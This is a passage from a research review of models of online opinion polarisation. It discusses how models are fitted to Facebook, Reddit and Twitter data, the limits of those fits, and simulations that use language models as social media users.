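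Many combinations of settings fitted almost equally well, so Valensise and colleagues examined the best 5% for each platform. For Facebook, these had relatively high values of all three settings, which they interpret as strong algorithmic filtering. But one of the three is the range of visible opinions, and a wide range is the opposite of a strict filter, so that interpretation rests on the other two. For Reddit and Gab, users' starting opinions mattered most, which means the model matched the final pattern largely by starting close to it.

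Valensise and colleagues also fitted the model by Baumann and colleagues, which did well except on Facebook, and one by de Arruda and colleagues, which did best on Reddit and Twitter. The homophily exponent and the controversy of the topic mattered most in the first model, while the ability to replace ties was essential in the second. Models with different mechanisms can thus fit the same data reasonably well. Valensise and colleagues didn't test any of the fitted models on data left out of the fit.

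A voter model can identify individual users' opinions accurately without fitting any parameters. In *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, Vendeville (2025) used retweets from the six months before the 2017 French presidential election. In the model, official party accounts and other political groups kept a fixed opinion, and everyone else copied the accounts they retweeted, in proportion to how often they retweeted them. Each user's most frequent opinion in the model matched the party they supported in 92.5% of cases.

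Vendeville never used those users' own party labels in the calculation, so this is a real test, but it's not a forecast of how opinions change. People mostly retweet accounts they already agree with, so the method would work even if nobody had ever influenced anybody. Among users who had retweeted political groups directly, the model was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for picking the party they retweeted most. The model did worse with data on follows or mentions, which are weaker signs of agreement. With mentions, it correctly identified only 2% of the far-right National Front's supporters.

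### One snapshot, four futures

Suppose a researcher finds two equal camps on a platform, with ρ = 0.2. At least four processes in the models could have produced this snapshot, and they lead to different outcomes.

| Process behind the snapshot | What happens next |
|---|---|
| People chose like-minded friends before joining and never change | ρ stays at 0.2 |
| People copy their friends, with fixed ties and no noise | One opinion eventually takes over |
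| People replace ties faster than they change opinions, with no noise | Full segregation |
| People replace ties, and noise keeps creating new disagreements | ρ stays near 0.2 while opinions and ties keep changing |

Researchers can't distinguish between these rows by fitting the snapshot more closely. They would need to follow the same users over time and record both their opinions and their ties. They could then measure φ directly by counting how many disagreements between friends end with a dropped tie and how many with a changed opinion. None of the fits described here uses such a count. They also don't estimate the share of opinion changes that come from the feed (λ in De Marzo and colleagues' model) or the effect of past success on how often people post, which drives the splits in Horn and colleagues' model.

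Even in repeated observations, friends who change their minds one after another may be affected by an unrecorded trait they share rather than influence each other, as Shalizi and Thomas showed. An experiment that changed the feeds of whole groups of connected users and then tracked unfollowing would provide much stronger evidence.

Statistical methods can't make up for missing data. Starnini and colleagues describe several ways to estimate tolerance or the point at which people start to reject a view, but these methods assume that the chosen model generated the data. They can therefore produce an estimate even when the model is wrong. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) distinguishes the parameters researchers could estimate with ideal data from those they can estimate with limited, noisy data. It tests the estimates on simulated users, whose true tolerance is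 known, unlike that of real platform users.

### Simulations with language models as users

Some researchers use language models as simulated users instead of writing an influence rule. Each simulated user receives a description of a person and some posts, and produces new posts or an updated opinion. Larooij and Törnberg used this approach in 2025 to test possible changes to social media platforms, including different recommendation systems.

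In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) based 100 agents on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, 73 of them Republicans and 27 Democrats. The agents discussed similar topics to the real users and kept those users' political leanings. Recommending posts that suited an agent's preferences led to more engagement and stronger echo chambers than recommending random posts. But the agents' descriptions came from the real users' tweets, so matching those users' politics doesn't show that the agents would change their minds as people do.

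*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* tested opinion change more directly. In its main simulations, 100 agents discussed remote work. One kind of recommender added 200 ties at the start, and the other showed each post to four extra people. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

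Part of that increase came from agents seeing more posts. When the researchers compared runs with the same number of views, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. The agents also couldn't drop ties, so the study can't show whether recommendations would split a network.

Unlike a spin, a language model can react to the tone of a post. The researchers took a post in favour of remote work and added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. The share of opposed agents who moved towards the author fell from 53% to 27%, and their average movement fell from 0.23 to 0.06. If people respond the same way, hostile posts from opponents would persuade fewer readers without necessarily repelling them.

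There are good reasons to doubt that people respond in the same way. After a message from the other side, the agents moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model, whereas experiments with people find little backlash. The agents also seem too easy to persuade. A single short post produced a movement of 0.23, which is about 11.5% of the whole scale and roughly three to five times the shift in the chatbot experiment that PsyPost describes. The comparison is rough because the topics differ. The agents also had no memory of earlier posts, and two of the three language models were slightly biased towards opposite sides of the debate.

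Researchers can also change the agents' influence rule without meaning to. *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026) simulated opinions about vaccines. With more varied prompts, the share of updates that moved agents away from their neighbours fell to 29.6%, while asking agents to recall memories about vaccination produced stronger negative reactions. The wording of the prompt may therefore affect whether agents attract or repel each other, which determines what a personalised feed does in the simpler models.
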